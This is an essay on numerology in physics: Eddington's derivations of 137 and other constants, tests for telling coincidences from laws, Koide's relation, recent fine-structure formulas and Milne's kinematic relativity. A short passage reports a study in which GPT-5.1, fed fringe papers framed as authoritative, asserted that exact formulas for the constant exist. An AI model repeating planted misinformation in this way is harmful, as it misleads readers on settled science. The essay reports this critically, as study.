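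But this intelligence starts with a great deal of information. Human senses evolved in this universe, and physicists developed concepts such as mass, charge and the wave function in response to experiments. If these concepts belong to the human system of thought, then anyone given that system also receives much of what the experiments showed. Eddington's derivations started from an equation less than two years old.

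### From 16 to 137

In 1928 the physicist Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that was consistent with special relativity. It contains four quantities that, unlike ordinary numbers, give a product of the opposite sign when two of them are multiplied in the opposite order. Multiplying the four together in every possible way gives 16 independent elements, including the number 1. Eddington used this algebra to calculate the inverse of the fine-structure constant, whose measured value is near 137.

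An electric force acts between two charges, so Eddington considered pairs. Pairing sixteen elements with sixteen gives a square array of 256 entries. If exchanging the two particles makes no difference, the entry in row 3, column 5 is the same as the entry in row 5, column 3. The diagonal has 16 entries, and the other 240 form 120 matching pairs, so there are 16 + 120 = 136 independent entries.

Eddington announced this result in *The charge of an electron* (1929). The measured value was 137.1, which differed from his by about three times the measurement's probable error, but he wrote that he could not persuade himself that the fault lay with the theory. As measurements continued to favour 137, he concluded that he had left out one unit and that the value was exactly 137, which he said he had "obtained by pure deduction". The change earned him the nickname Sir Arthur Adding-One. In *The Expanding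 Universe* (1933), he associated the extra unit with changes in the distance between the two charges.

For a while the evidence supported Eddington. The Swedish publication *Kosmos* (1936) calculated 136.9 from the best constants available, which agreed with 137 within the margin of error. Some physicists preferred 137.3, but Eddington replied that this figure depended on a complicated theory and was not a hard fact of observation. He was right to doubt 137.3, but the modern value is 137.036, with a margin of error far too small to allow 137.

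Eddington counted correctly, but he also had to show that the count determines the strength of a force. Kilmister (1995), in *Electric charge*, describes the first part of Eddington's problem as how to connect 136, a number of algebraic elements, with a constant of electricity. The same array also contains 120 matching pairs and 256 places, so a different measurement could have led him to a different count.

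Eddington's premises also had empirical input. Kilmister notes that difficulties in explaining the spectrum of hydrogen inspired Dirac's work. Eddington also used the exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons can be in the same state. Wolfgang Pauli had proposed it in 1925 to explain the spectra and structure of atoms.

### The number of particles

In 1923 Eddington thought the number of particles in the universe was probably an accident. Ten years later he still called it the one arbitrary element in the design of the universe, though he suspected it might have a theoretical basis. He then claimed to deduce it as 2 × 136 × 2²⁵⁶, or about 3.15 × 10⁷⁹, half of them protons and half electrons. The exponent 256 is the number of places in the array. In a lecture quoted by Today in Science History, he gave all 80 digits of the number of protons.

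Broad explains that Eddington held that electrons are not the kind of thing one can count, and interpreted the number of particles as the largest value that a certain whole-number quantity in quantum theory can take. This makes the claim less strange but also makes the number hard to test directly. Astronomers now estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ protons, but they do not know whether the whole universe is finite.

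Eddington later reduced the number by a quarter. *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics* (Durham, 2004) gives the formula in *Fundamental Theory* as 3/2 × 136 × 2²⁵⁶. Eddington used this figure to calculate the strength of gravity and got 6.6665 × 10⁻⁸ in the units of the time, very close to the measured 6.670 × 10⁻⁸. The original factor of 2 would have given 5.77 × 10⁻⁸. He had an algebraic argument for changing the factor to 3/2, but he could also have worked out which factor to use from the measured strength of gravity.

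### The proton and the electron

Eddington's derivation of the proton-electron mass ratio is easier to follow, because he described his steps in *The Expanding Universe*. He began with the equation 136*x* − 1 = 0, which gave only the mass of the electron, in suitable units. He thought it unfair to leave out the proton, which seemed just as fundamental, so he added a term in *x*² to give the equation two solutions, one for each particle.

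He then needed a number to multiply *x*². Earlier in the argument he had found that four-dimensional space-time has 10 degrees of freedom, which is also the number of independent entries in a symmetrical array of four rows and four columns. "Here is our chance", he wrote, and put in the 10. The equation became

10*x*² − 136*x* + 1 = 0.

Its solutions are (136 ± √18,456)/20, or about 13.5926 and 0.007357. Dividing the larger by the smaller gives 1,847.6. The measured ratio he cited was 1,847.0, with a probable error of half a unit, and he declared the agreement complete.

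The agreement is less impressive because Eddington could have chosen other coefficients. Replacing 10 with 9 would have given a ratio of about 2,053, and replacing it with 11 would have given about 1,679. Using 137 instead of 136 would have given about 1,875. Eddington's reason for returning to 136 was that a single particle has no partner whose distance can change. But he knew the measured ratio when he made these choices, and he admitted that he did not yet have a clear theory of the equation.

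In a footnote, Eddington dismissed another measurement of the ratio, about 10 units lower, as irrelevant because it was based on a value of 137.3 for the inverse fine-structure constant. That measurement was close to the modern value of 1,836.15. When physicists settled on a ratio near 1,836, Eddington replaced the final 1 in his equation with (137/136) to the power 5/6, about 1.0061, which lowered his result to 1,836.34. He explained that the old equation described the particles in an idealised system, while the new one described them as people observe them.

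Durham, who is sympathetic to Eddington, calls this part of the theory unremarkable and thinks critics have made too much of it. But he says Eddington repeatedly used a "fudge factor" to convert between 136 and 137. More seriously, Eddington's equation treats the proton as a basic particle like the electron. The proton is made of quarks, and most of its mass comes from the energy of the strong force that binds them, which the equation leaves out.

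### The table of constants

Kragh reprints Eddington's final results beside the measurements of the 1940s. The table below gives the main ones, with modern values added.

| Quantity | Eddington | Measured in the 1940s | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse fine-structure constant | 137 | 137.009 | 137.036 |
| Proton-electron mass ratio | 1,836.34 | 1,836.27 | 1,836.15 |
| Electron mass (10⁻²⁸ g) | 9.10924 | 9.1066 | 9.10938 |
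| Elementary charge (10⁻¹⁰ esu) | 4.80333 | 4.8025 | 4.80320 |
| Planck's constant (10⁻²⁷ erg s) | 6.62504 | 6.6242 | 6.62607 |
| Gravitational constant (10⁻⁸ cm³ g⁻¹ s⁻²) | 6.6665 | 6.670 | 6.6743 |
| Neutron's magnetic moment (nuclear magnetons) | 1.9371 | 1.935 | 1.9130 |
| Hubble constant (km/s per megaparsec) | 572.36 | 560 | about 67 to 73 |

Eddington's values for the electron's mass, its charge and Planck's constant were closer to the modern ones than the experimental values of his time. These results are the best evidence for his theory, but they are not independent. Pure numbers cannot give a mass in grams, so he took some quantities from measurement, including the speed of light and a constant from the hydrogen spectrum. He combined them with 137, his mass ratio and small corrections made from powers of 137/136. The three results therefore test little more than 137, the mass ratio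 and his choice of corrections, which he made when he already knew the approximate answers.

As measurements have improved since the 1940s, Eddington's dimensionless numbers 137 and 1,836.34 have both ended up further from the measured values, and the differences are now many thousands of times the experimental error. He claimed that his gravitational constant was accurate to one part in 5,000, but it is off by about one part in 850.

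### The expansion of the universe

Eddington claimed that he could calculate the Hubble constant without astronomical observations. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and the further away they are, the faster they recede. The Hubble constant is the speed of recession for each megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years) of distance.

His calculation depended on the cosmological constant, a term that Einstein had added to his equations in 1917 and later dropped. Eddington regarded it as a repulsion that drives the expansion of the universe and also as the natural standard of length. Relativity gave him one relation between the number of particles in the universe and its radius. He got a second by equating the radius divided by the square root of that number with a length in the theory of the electron, about 3 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres. He could then solve for both the number and the radius.

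In 1931 this gave Eddington a cosmological constant of 9.8 × 10⁻⁵⁵ per square centimetre. The radius in his theory is the reciprocal of the constant's square root, about 1.01 × 10²⁷ centimetres or 327 megaparsecs. Dividing the speed of light by √3 times this radius gives an expansion rate of 528 kilometres per second per megaparsec, which he later revised to 572. Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason had measured about 560. MacTutor's *Eddington on the Expanding Universe* reprints an extract in which Eddington called the agreement "full confirmation".

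But the galaxies are much further away than Hubble thought. In 1952 Walter Baade announced that astronomers had confused two kinds of pulsating star when they estimated the distances, and correcting the mistake roughly doubled the estimates. Allan Sandage and others found more errors, and by 1958 Sandage estimated the Hubble constant at about 75. Modern methods give values from about 67 to 73, so Eddington's final figure was about eight times too large.

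A deduction from the nature of measurement could not have included Hubble's mistake about the stars, so Eddington's figure agreed with Hubble's mistaken one either by chance or because he had used it to guide his choices. He wrote in *The Expanding Universe* that "the danger of unconscious fudging is greatly exaggerated", but he had plenty of freedom in those choices. In the same book he left a factor of √2 undecided and predicted only that the result would lie between 500 and 1,000.

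Durham argues that the relation between the universe and the atom still roughly holds with a Hubble constant of 72 if one raises the number of particles to about 10⁸¹. Even then, one side of the relation is about eight times the other, and Eddington claimed to have deduced the number of particles exactly. He was right to keep the cosmological constant when most cosmologists had given it up, since astronomers found in 1998 that the universe's expansion is speeding up. But his value for it was about 90 times too large.

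### How physicists responded

In a 1929 letter, Pauli called Eddington's argument for 136 "complete nonsense" and "romantic poetry, not physics". In January 1931 three young physicists, Guido Beck, Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Riezler, published a spoof of it in the German journal *Die Naturwissenschaften*. They pretended to derive the temperature of absolute zero, −273 degrees Celsius, from the degrees of freedom of a crystal, using the formula 2 × 137 − 1 = 273. The joke was that the number 273 depends on the Celsius scale. The editor took the paper seriously and had to print a correction.

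Eddington defended his theory before many of the founders of quantum mechanics at a conference in Warsaw in 1938. Gross writes in *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory* that Niels Bohr, John von Neumann, Eugene Wigner and others criticised it. Hendrik Kramers said that he seemed to be hearing about another quantum theory that lacked the usual formulas and contradicted the ordinary theory in many places. George Gamow later gave Kramers a mock medal for "the masterpiece of polite scolding". Eddington answered that he was trying to do for quantum mechanics what Einstein had done for classical physics.

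In 1942 Dirac, Rudolf Peierls and Maurice Pryce published a similar criticism. They argued that Eddington's mechanics was in many ways completely different from quantum mechanics, and that he sometimes used concepts that had no place in quantum mechanics. The criticism mattered because he had presented his results as consequences of principles that physicists already accepted.

The disagreement also affected astronomy. In Eddington's theory, the pressure inside a white dwarf, a small and very dense dead star, grows as the 5/3 power of its density. The same is true in standard theory at moderate densities, but at higher ones the electrons move at nearly the speed of light, and the pressure grows only as the 4/3 power. Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar had used this to show that no white dwarf can have more than about 1.4 times the mass of the Sun. Eddington publicly rejected the limit in 1935, but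 astronomers have since measured many white dwarfs and found none clearly above it.

Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, supported Eddington enthusiastically in the late 1930s. He lost interest as he realised he could not express the theory in terms other physicists would understand. In an essay written in 1940, he admitted that an important part of it was beyond him. A preface to a later edition of *The Expanding Universe* says that nobody except Eddington ever claimed to be convinced by his solutions.

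Some physicists dismissed the theory without studying it. Broad asked his expert colleagues whether he could trust Eddington's results, and they always said no, but he was sure that none of them had worked through the arguments. He said they believed that such a theory must be wrong somewhere and that finding the mistake would waste their time. Eddington did little to help them, since about 70 per cent of the references in his papers on the theory were to his own work, compared with an average of about 10 per cent in physics.

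### What later readers have valued

Durham thinks Eddington's questions were better than his answers. Physicists always measure a particle's position relative to other objects, which are also subject to quantum uncertainty. Eddington tried to include this uncertainty in his theory from the start. Durham also finds early versions of ideas from quantum field theory in the theory, such as a vacuum whose fluctuations can create particles, though he concedes that much of it is outdated and wrong. Kilmister also takes Eddington's problems seriously, and reconstructs them as Eddington would have seen them.

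The philosopher Steven French has revived interest in Eddington's *structuralism*, the view that physics describes only how things are related, not what they are in themselves. For example, two quarter-turns of a square equal a half-turn, and four return it to its starting position. Moving the hand of a four-hour clock forward an hour at a time follows the same pattern. A reader could not tell from a table of these combinations whether it described the square or the clock. Eddington thought that all physical knowledge was of this kind, and he used group theory, the mathematics of such patterns, to make the idea precise.

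Broad pointed out that structuralism could be true and important even if selective subjectivism were false. A physicist could agree that physics describes only structure and still hold that people discover the structure by experiment. Structuralism also gives Eddington part of an answer to Broad's objection about numbers, because a structure can contain definite numbers. For example, exactly 24 rotations leave a cube looking the same, and anyone can work this out without handling a cube. But these rotations do not determine the cube's weight, and Eddington never gave other physicists a convincing reason why the 136 entries in his array should determine how strongly two charges attract.

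## How to tell a numerical coincidence from a law

Eddington's 137 and the Titius-Bode rule both agreed well with measurements at first, and both failed later. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula for wavelengths of light emitted by hydrogen. He could not explain why it worked, but it helped lead to the quantum theory of the atom. It would be useful to tell such formulas apart before better measurements settle the matter.

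*Numerology* here means matching a measured number with a formula that no accepted mechanism explains. An *empirical formula* also lacks an explanation, but it covers many measurements with only one or two adjustable numbers, as Kepler's law does for the planets. A *prediction* is a value stated before anyone has measured it accurately.

A numerological formula can be right. *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants* (Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda, 2016) gives an example from the law for the heat that a perfectly black object radiates. The law contains the number 40.8026, which equals 2π⁵/15. Someone who noticed this without knowing Max Planck's theory of radiation would be practising numerology, but the theory leads to exactly this expression. In *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, the statistician I. J. Good called a formula correct if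 a good explanation for it exists, even if nobody has found that explanation yet.

### The counting test

A close match is impressive only if few equally simple formulas could have produced one. Suppose a million formulas have values spread evenly in logarithm over six decades, so that as many lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The numbers within one part in 100,000 of a target, above or below, cover 0.00002/2.303, or about 0.0000087, of a decade (2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10). That is about 1.4 millionths of the six decades, so about 1.4 of the million formulas would match by chance, whatever the target is. Ten thousand formulas would give only 0.014 matches, and a match would then deserve attention. Each further digit of agreement offsets a tenfold increase in the number of formulas.

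Amir and colleagues took 14 numbers (1 to 9, π, e and three others) and combined them three at a time with seven operations, such as multiplying and taking powers. This gave about 134,000 expressions, which matched roughly 86 per cent of three-digit numbers but only 1.2 per cent of five-digit ones. When they allowed many more mathematical constants, the share of five-digit numbers matched rose to 42 per cent.

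The answer therefore depends on which formulas one counts, and someone who draws up the list after seeing which formula matched can make it very short. It also depends on how many constants people try to match. With 26 different five-digit constants and a 1.2 per cent chance of matching each, the chance of at least one success is about 27 per cent.

### Good's criteria

Good proposed eight questions to ask about a formula. Four concern accuracy: whether the formula agreed with the measurements when it came out, whether it agrees with the latest ones, how many digits are correct, and whether the agreement has improved or got worse. A true formula gains correct digits as measurements improve, while a coincidence usually stops at the digits it started with. He also asked how simple the formula is, how probable it was before anyone compared it with data, whether it is likely to survive future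 experiments, and whether it belongs to a family of similar formulas that also work.

Good scored each formula by taking the number of correct digits and subtracting the formula's complexity, also expressed in digits. To estimate complexity, he ranked numbers and operations, partly by how often they appeared in two physics articles but mostly by his own judgement, and he admitted that the ranking was subjective. A 2 or a 3 adds much less complexity than 136.

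His judgement was not always reliable. Around 1989 he proposed that the neutron outweighs the proton by a fraction equal to 136/720 times a slightly adjusted fine-structure constant. He put the odds in favour of this between 2 to 1 and 46 to 1. It is now about 15 standard errors from the measured value. (A measurement normally falls within two standard errors of the truth.)

A measurement made after a formula was published is much stronger evidence for it than an earlier one, as the discovery of Uranus was for the Titius-Bode rule. The number of formulas the author tried and rejected then hardly matters. But only the digits that the later measurement added count this way, and if a hundred people publish different predictions, one may be right by luck.

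### Balmer's hydrogen formula

Hydrogen gives off light at sharply defined wavelengths. Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, fitted the four visible ones with

λ = 364.56 × *m*²/(*m*² − 4) nanometres,

where *m* is 3, 4, 5 or 6. For *m* = 3 this gives 656.21, the same as Anders Ångström's measurement to two decimal places. The largest error in the four was about one part in 40,000.

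Balmer adjusted one number, 364.56, to fit the wavelengths of four lines, which leaves three independent ratios between them to test the formula. If each ratio had a 1 in 5,000 chance of agreeing this well by coincidence, the probability that all three would agree is 1 in 125 billion. Even if Balmer had tried a million equally simple formulas, the chance that any of them would fit this well would be less than 1 in 100,000. According to MacTutor, he knew of only those four lines when he calculated a fifth, at *m* = 7. A colleague then told him that others had already measured it, along with several more, and the formula fitted them all.

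Niels Bohr explained Balmer's formula in 1913. He supposed the electron in hydrogen can have only certain energies, proportional to −1/*n*² for whole numbers *n*, and gives off light when it drops from one to another. The wavelength of the light is inversely proportional to the energy lost. For a drop from *m* to 2, that energy is proportional to 1/4 − 1/*m*², so the wavelengths follow Balmer's formula. Good notes that Bohr designed this rule to explain the formula, after a colleague showed it to him. But Bohr also calculated Balmer's adjustable number from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant, and came within about 6 per cent. The same rule gives further series of lines, for drops to 1, 3 and so on.

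### The proton, the electron and 6π⁵

Friedrich Lenz's 1951 paper, which Amir and colleagues reprint, is two sentences and a footnote long. He pointed out that then the best measured value of the proton-electron mass ratio, 1,836.12 ± 0.05, coincided with 6π⁵, which is 1,836.118.

Amir and colleagues calculated that a number like the proton-to-electron mass ratio had a 1.2 per cent chance of matching one of their expressions. Good scored seven formulas for the ratio, and only Lenz's scored above zero, at 0.9. Eddington's scored −3.5. Good thought that Lenz's formula had been a better than even bet when it was published.

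The formula 6π⁵ does not give the exact ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), the standard international list, gives 1,836.152673426 with an uncertainty of 0.000000032, so 6π⁵ is more than a million standard errors away. It is still within one part in 53,000, and I. J. Good thought there might be a reason for the close match. He compared it to William Prout's suggestion of 1815 that all atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's. In a table of 49 elements, 27 weights are within 0.1 of a whole number, where chance would give about 10. Prout was wrong about the exact weights, but nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which have nearly equal masses. Nobody has found a comparable reason for 6π⁵.

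### Koide's relation

In the early 1980s the physicist Yoshio Koide proposed a relation between the masses of the electron, the muon and the tau, three particles that differ mainly in mass:

(*m*ₑ + *m*_μ + *m*_τ)/(√*m*ₑ + √*m*_μ + √*m*_τ)² = 2/3.

The left side would be 1/3 if the masses were equal and close to 1 if one were far larger than the others, so 2/3 is halfway between the extremes. The measured masses give 0.666664.

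Given the electron and muon masses, Koide's relation predicts a tau mass of 1,776.97 MeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). The measured value in 1982 was 1,784.2, with an uncertainty of 3.2, so the prediction looked wrong. *A note on Koide's lepton mass relation* lists three measurements from about ten years later: 1,776.3, 1,776.9 and 1,777.6. *Charged-Lepton Koide Geometry from a Green-Dressed Compact Family Cycle* (2026) gives the 2026 value as 1,776.93, with an uncertainty of 0.09. If the true mass had been equally likely to lie anywhere within 10 MeV of the 1982 measurement, the chance of it falling within 0.1 MeV of Koide's prediction would have been 1 in 100, and he could not have chosen his formula to fit the later measurements.

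In *What Physics Does The Charged Lepton Mass Relation Tell Us?* (2018), Koide raised a serious objection to his own relation. It works for "pole" masses, roughly the masses of free particles, but theories usually relate "running" masses, which change with the energy at which physicists probe a particle. For the running masses at the energy of the Z boson, a heavy particle, the relation is off by about 0.19 per cent, nearly a hundred standard errors. Yukinari Sumino proposed in 2009 that undiscovered particles cancel the difference, but Koide thinks the model has serious shortcomings, and nobody has detected the particles.

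Physicists are still trying to build Koide's relation into theories, as in *A Catalog of Lepton Mass Textures from Koide and Alikhanov Relations* (2026). *Another relation among the neutrino mass-squared differences?* (2026) finds a similar relation for neutrinos, but with 3/4 in place of 2/3 and differences of squared masses in place of masses. Because both the number and the quantities could be changed to get a match, the new relation adds little support to Koide's. Koide's relation is simple and made a successful prediction, so it does better on Good's questions than 6π⁵, but it may still be a coincidence.

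### Formulas for the fine-structure constant

The best measurements of the inverse of the fine-structure constant agree to nine digits but differ slightly after that. Two groups measured how atoms recoil when they absorb laser light. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) reports that caesium atoms gave 137.035999046 in 2018 and rubidium atoms gave 137.035999206 in 2020, a gap of more than five standard errors. A third measurement, based on the electron's magnetism, gave 137.035999166. CODATA recommends 137.035999177.

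A formula can match a measurement closely by coincidence. In 1969 Armand Wyler combined the volumes of certain higher-dimensional shapes and got 137.0360824 for the inverse of the fine-structure constant. The measured value was then about 137.0360, with an uncertainty of 0.0002. His formula simplifies to the fourth root of 2¹⁹ × 5 × π¹¹/3⁷. About 40,000 expressions have this form with exponents no larger than his, and the chance that any of them would match the 1969 value within its uncertainty is below 1 per cent. But more precise measurements have since shown that the formula is wrong by about 4,000 standard errors. The count of 40,000 was probably far too low, because Wyler could have used other shapes and powers.

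Physicists doubted Wyler's reasoning before measurements ruled out his value. Jentschura and Nándori (2014), in *Attempts at a determination of the fine-structure constant from first principles*, point out that he started from an equation for a particle that interacts with nothing, although the constant measures the strength of an interaction. They also report an objection that one of his coefficients was wrong.

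In 2018, Michael Atiyah, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, announced a derivation of the fine-structure constant. In *Atiyah and the Fine-Structure Constant* (Preposterous Universe), the physicist Sean Carroll wrote that he could find no electromagnetism in it, and that people who tried to reproduce the calculation doubted its result. Nobody can apply the counting test until people agree on the value the formula gives.

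Carroll also argued that physicists should not expect a simple formula for this constant, and compared the search for one to deriving the average temperature in Los Angeles. The constant's value depends on energy, and is about 1/128 at the energy of the Z boson. He did not think this was decisive, because the value at zero energy is a single number. But that number depends on the masses of all the charged particles, including the top quark. Current theory also calculates the electron's charge from two more basic quantities, a coupling strength and an angle. These are good reasons to distrust formulas for 137.036, though the more basic quantities might still have simple values.

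### Recent derivations and language models

New derivations keep appearing. *A First-Principles Derivation of the Fine-Structure Constant* (2025) used an eight-dimensional number system and got 137.035577 for the constant's inverse, about 20,000 standard errors from the recommended value. Six months later, a revision titled *A Purely Mathematical Derivation of the Fine-Structure Constant* (Macedonia, 2026) reported 137.035999143 with "zero free parameters" and put the odds against coincidence at no less than a million to one. That estimate does not account for the earlier attempt. The numbers printed in the revision also add up to 137.035999102, which is 3.6 standard errors from the recommended value.

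Some authors say language models helped them. *Solving Alpha* (2026) lists Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and ChatGPT as assistants. Its first formula, 360/φ² − 2/φ³, where φ is the golden ratio (about 1.618), gave 137.0356. A later version added two small terms and matched the rubidium result almost exactly. With only the first of those terms, it would have matched the value from the electron's magnetism instead. The 360 is the number of degrees in a circle, a human convention like the Celsius scale in the 1931 spoof of Eddington.

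In another 2026 case, an amateur posted *A geometric heuristic for the inverse fine-structure constant α*, which gives a formula that matches the recommended value to every digit. The formula adds a small correction to 137 that includes a division by 24. The author says the 24 "appeared by chance" while Gemini Pro was running a brute-force search on mistaken instructions.

In July 2026, Louis Kauffman and Christoph Schiller published a derivation that started from a formula Hans de Vries had guessed in 2004. Motion Mountain's *Calculating the fine structure constant, part 2* acknowledges that the formula disagrees with the rubidium measurement by ten standard errors.

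| Measurement or formula | Inverse fine-structure constant |
|---|---|
| Caesium atoms | 137.035999046 ± 0.000000027 |
| Electron's magnetism | 137.035999166 ± 0.000000015 |
| Rubidium atoms | 137.035999206 ± 0.000000011 |
| CODATA recommended value | 137.035999177 ± 0.000000021 |
| De Vries | 137.035999096 |
| Macedonia, as reported | 137.035999143 |
| *A geometric heuristic for the inverse fine-structure constant α* | 137.035999177 |
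| *Solving Alpha* | 137.035999207 |

Language models can also make such formulas look respectable. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 ten fringe papers on the constant and told it to treat them as authoritative. Its answer was then that exact formulas for the constant exist, which two physicists scored 0 out of 10. Without the papers, its answer was that no valid formula exists, which they scored 7 and 8.

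### What automated search changes

A computer that tests a billion formulas a second gets through a trillion in about 17 minutes. If their values are spread over six orders of magnitude, about 22 will match the recommended value of the fine-structure constant within its uncertainty by chance. Starting from 137 makes the search easier because the formula has to match only the remaining 0.035999177. One match can be expected from about 12 million formulas, compared with 45 billion for the full value.

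The counting test depends on how many equally simple formulas exist, whether or not anyone tries them, so fast search does not make a match with a simple formula less surprising. But it lets people reach much more complicated formulas, where matches are plentiful, and they may publish one without knowing how many the program rejected. In *The fine structure constant and numerical alchemy*, Dattoli (2010) illustrated this by constructing a formula from π and 137 that fitted every known digit of the constant but had no physical meaning.

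A program can also do the counting test by running the same search on numbers with no physical meaning. *Numerical search for a fundamental theory* did this for an angle that describes how the weak and electromagnetic forces mix. Only five of 300 neighbouring intervals contained an expression as simple as the one that matched the angle, so the chance of a match that simple was 1.7 per cent. The result still depends on which functions a person chooses for the program. For a second constant, the match looked ordinary when the program built expressions from four basic functions, but had only a 2 per cent chance when it used five.

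A more precise measurement tests existing formulas against digits they could not have been fitted to. *Preparing for a next-generation measurement of the fine-structure constant* (Roth, 2025) describes plans at Berkeley for a new experiment that could rule out most of the formulas in the table. One of them might well survive, since their values are spread across the range where the answer is likely to be. Its author could then fairly claim a successful prediction, but the counting test would have to include all the formulas that failed.

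## A universe from the equivalence of observers: Milne's kinematic relativity and the dispute of 1937

In 1932 the Oxford astrophysicist Edward Arthur Milne (1896–1950) began to build a theory of the universe on the premise that observers in every galaxy see the same thing. He called it *kinematic relativity* because it started from motion rather than forces. Milne mainly wanted to derive the laws of motion and gravity, whereas Eddington had tried to calculate the constants of physics. In 1937 Milne's method set off a dispute in *Nature* over whether this kind of reasoning was science.

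By the early 1930s most astronomers accepted that the galaxies are moving apart. At a meeting in 1931, one speaker said that nobody knew why space was expanding and probably nobody ever would. Milne took up cosmology in response to this pessimism, according to Dąbek's *Edward A. Milne's Philosophy of Science* (2019).

### Measuring with clocks and light

Milne gave his observers clocks, instruments for measuring angles, and lamps for sending light signals. He did not allow them rulers, because he thought nobody could define what it means for a ruler to keep its length when someone moves it.

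To measure the distance to a galaxy, an observer sends a flash of light at time *t*₁ and receives its reflection at time *t*₂, as in radar. The observer takes the flash to have arrived halfway between, at (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2, and defines the distance as *c*(*t*₂ − *t*₁)/2, where *c* is the speed of light. If the flash leaves when the universe is 4 billion years old and returns when it is 9 billion years old, it reached the galaxy at 6.5 billion years, and the galaxy was then 2.5 billion light years away.

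Milne's definition of distance by the travel time of light is clear, although Eddington joked that when he visited the Cavendish Laboratory he found people using rigid scales, not flashing lights at each other. The definition also makes the constant speed of light a convention, as the mathematician William McCrea pointed out. If distance means the time light takes, light must cover it at the standard speed.

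Milne's other main premise was the *cosmological principle*. Robertson (1935), in *Kinematics and World-Structure*, stated it as the principle that all observers, each working from his own measurements, give identical descriptions of the whole system. The astronomer Willem de Sitter objected that we cannot ask observers in distant galaxies what they see.

### Why distant galaxies recede faster

Milne could explain the expansion without gravity. Suppose many particles leave the same place at the same moment and coast at different speeds. After a time *t*, a particle with speed *v* is at a distance *r* = *vt*, so its speed is *r*/*t*. This is Hubble's law, with a Hubble constant of 1/*t*. As Durham (2003) notes in *Numerology and the Cosmos*, the fastest particles are the furthest away because they are the fastest. The Hubble constant accepted in the 1930s, 560 km/s/Mpc, gives an age of about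 1.7 billion years for the universe. Modern values give 13.4 to 14.6 billion, close to the accepted 13.8 billion. The agreement is partly luck, because the expansion slowed down at first and later sped up.

An observer in any galaxy of Milne's universe can regard that galaxy as the centre. If each galaxy in a line recedes from its two neighbours at half the speed of light, then by Einstein's rule for combining speeds, an observer in one of them sees the second galaxy along receding at 0.8 of the speed of light and the third at about 0.93. The line can go on forever without any galaxy reaching the speed of light. Milne's universe therefore holds infinitely many galaxies inside a sphere of radius *ct*, and observers in all of them have the same view.

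### Two kinds of time

Milne had to define what it means for a clock to run evenly. He proposed that observers mark their clocks so that the galaxies appear to move at constant speed, and he called the result kinematic time, *t*. The galaxies therefore move at constant speed in *t*-time by definition. The philosopher Grünbaum (1973), in *Philosophical appraisal of E. A. Milne's alternative to Einstein's STR*, wrote that Milne had only "purportedly" done without rigid bodies and material clocks. Real observers need a physical clock, and they have to find out by observation whether it keeps *t*-time.

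Milne added a second scale, dynamical time, which he wrote as τ:

τ = *t*₀ log(*t*/*t*₀) + *t*₀,

where *t*₀ is the present age of the universe in *t*-time and log is the natural logarithm. The two scales agree today and run at the same rate today. But each time we halve *t*, τ goes back by the same amount, 0.69 *t*₀, so the beginning of *t*-time is infinitely long ago in τ-time. On the τ scale the galaxies do not recede.

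Milne thought that atoms keep *t*-time and that planets keep τ-time. If so, the further back in time one goes, the faster the Earth orbited as measured by atomic clocks. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reasoned that if chemical reactions keep *t*-time, they supplied animals with less power in the remote past, as measured in dynamical units, and life may have become possible only at a certain date.

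The astrophysicist Herbert Dingle made fun of the two time scales. Milne had said that a galaxy would move away from the end of a rigid bar joining it to us if we deem the bar rigid in *t*-time, but not if we deem it rigid in τ-time. Dingle complained that everything depended on what we deem. This is a fair objection to Milne's claim that he had settled whether the galaxies are really receding, but it does not refute his claim about atoms and planets, because astronomers can compare an atomic clock with a planet's orbit.

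### Dynamics "without recourse to experience"

In a 1937 Royal Society paper, Milne wrote that it was possible to derive the laws of dynamics rationally, "without recourse to experience". *Referee's report by Paul Adrien Maurice Dirac* (1936) records that Dirac recommended printing the paper in full.

Part of such a derivation does follow from the cosmological principle. The universe looks the same in every direction from a galaxy, so there is no reason for a free particle at rest beside the galaxy to accelerate one way rather than another, and it stays there. Leibniz had argued the same way about a balance with equal weights.

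If the particle is moving past the galaxies, its line of motion is a special direction, and it could speed up or slow down along that line by an amount that symmetry does not determine. Under the ordinary law of inertia, a slow particle drifts towards galaxies that are already receding in its direction of travel, so its speed relative to its surroundings halves each time the universe doubles in age. A law under which that speed fell to a quarter, or stayed the same, would also look the same from every galaxy, as the cosmological principle requires.

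In *On the Origin of Laws of Nature* (1937), Milne explained that he had found the relation between kinematic and dynamical time by comparing the dynamics he had deduced with Newton's, which rests on experiment. Newton's laws were therefore a target for the derivation, even though its axioms include no measurements.

Robertson found other assumptions that Milne had not stated. One was that light can travel between two events by only one path. This may hold on average, but since 1979 astronomers have found many objects whose light reaches us by several paths, because the gravity of a galaxy in between bends it. Dąbek adds that Milne took the recession of the galaxies, Hubble's law and the constant speed of light into account from the outset. Milne admitted that knowledge of empirical science had guided his work, but he held that he never appealed to a specific observation in a deduction.

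The cosmological principle also owes a lot to astronomy. Haldane pointed out that it would have seemed fantastic to Aristotle or Ptolemy. It became plausible only after astronomers found that the Sun is one of many stars in one of many galaxies.

### What the premises allow

Howard Robertson, an American cosmologist, worked out every kind of universe that Milne's observers could find themselves in if the cosmological principle holds. In each of them, the interval *ds* between two nearby events satisfies

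*ds*² = *dt*² − *R*(*t*)² *du*²/*c*².

Here *t* is the time on clocks moving with the galaxies, and *du* is the separation of the events on a fixed map of space. The map's scale, *R*(*t*), grows as the universe expands. The map can be flat, as in Euclid's geometry, curved like the surface of a globe, or curved the opposite way, as in Lobachevsky's geometry.

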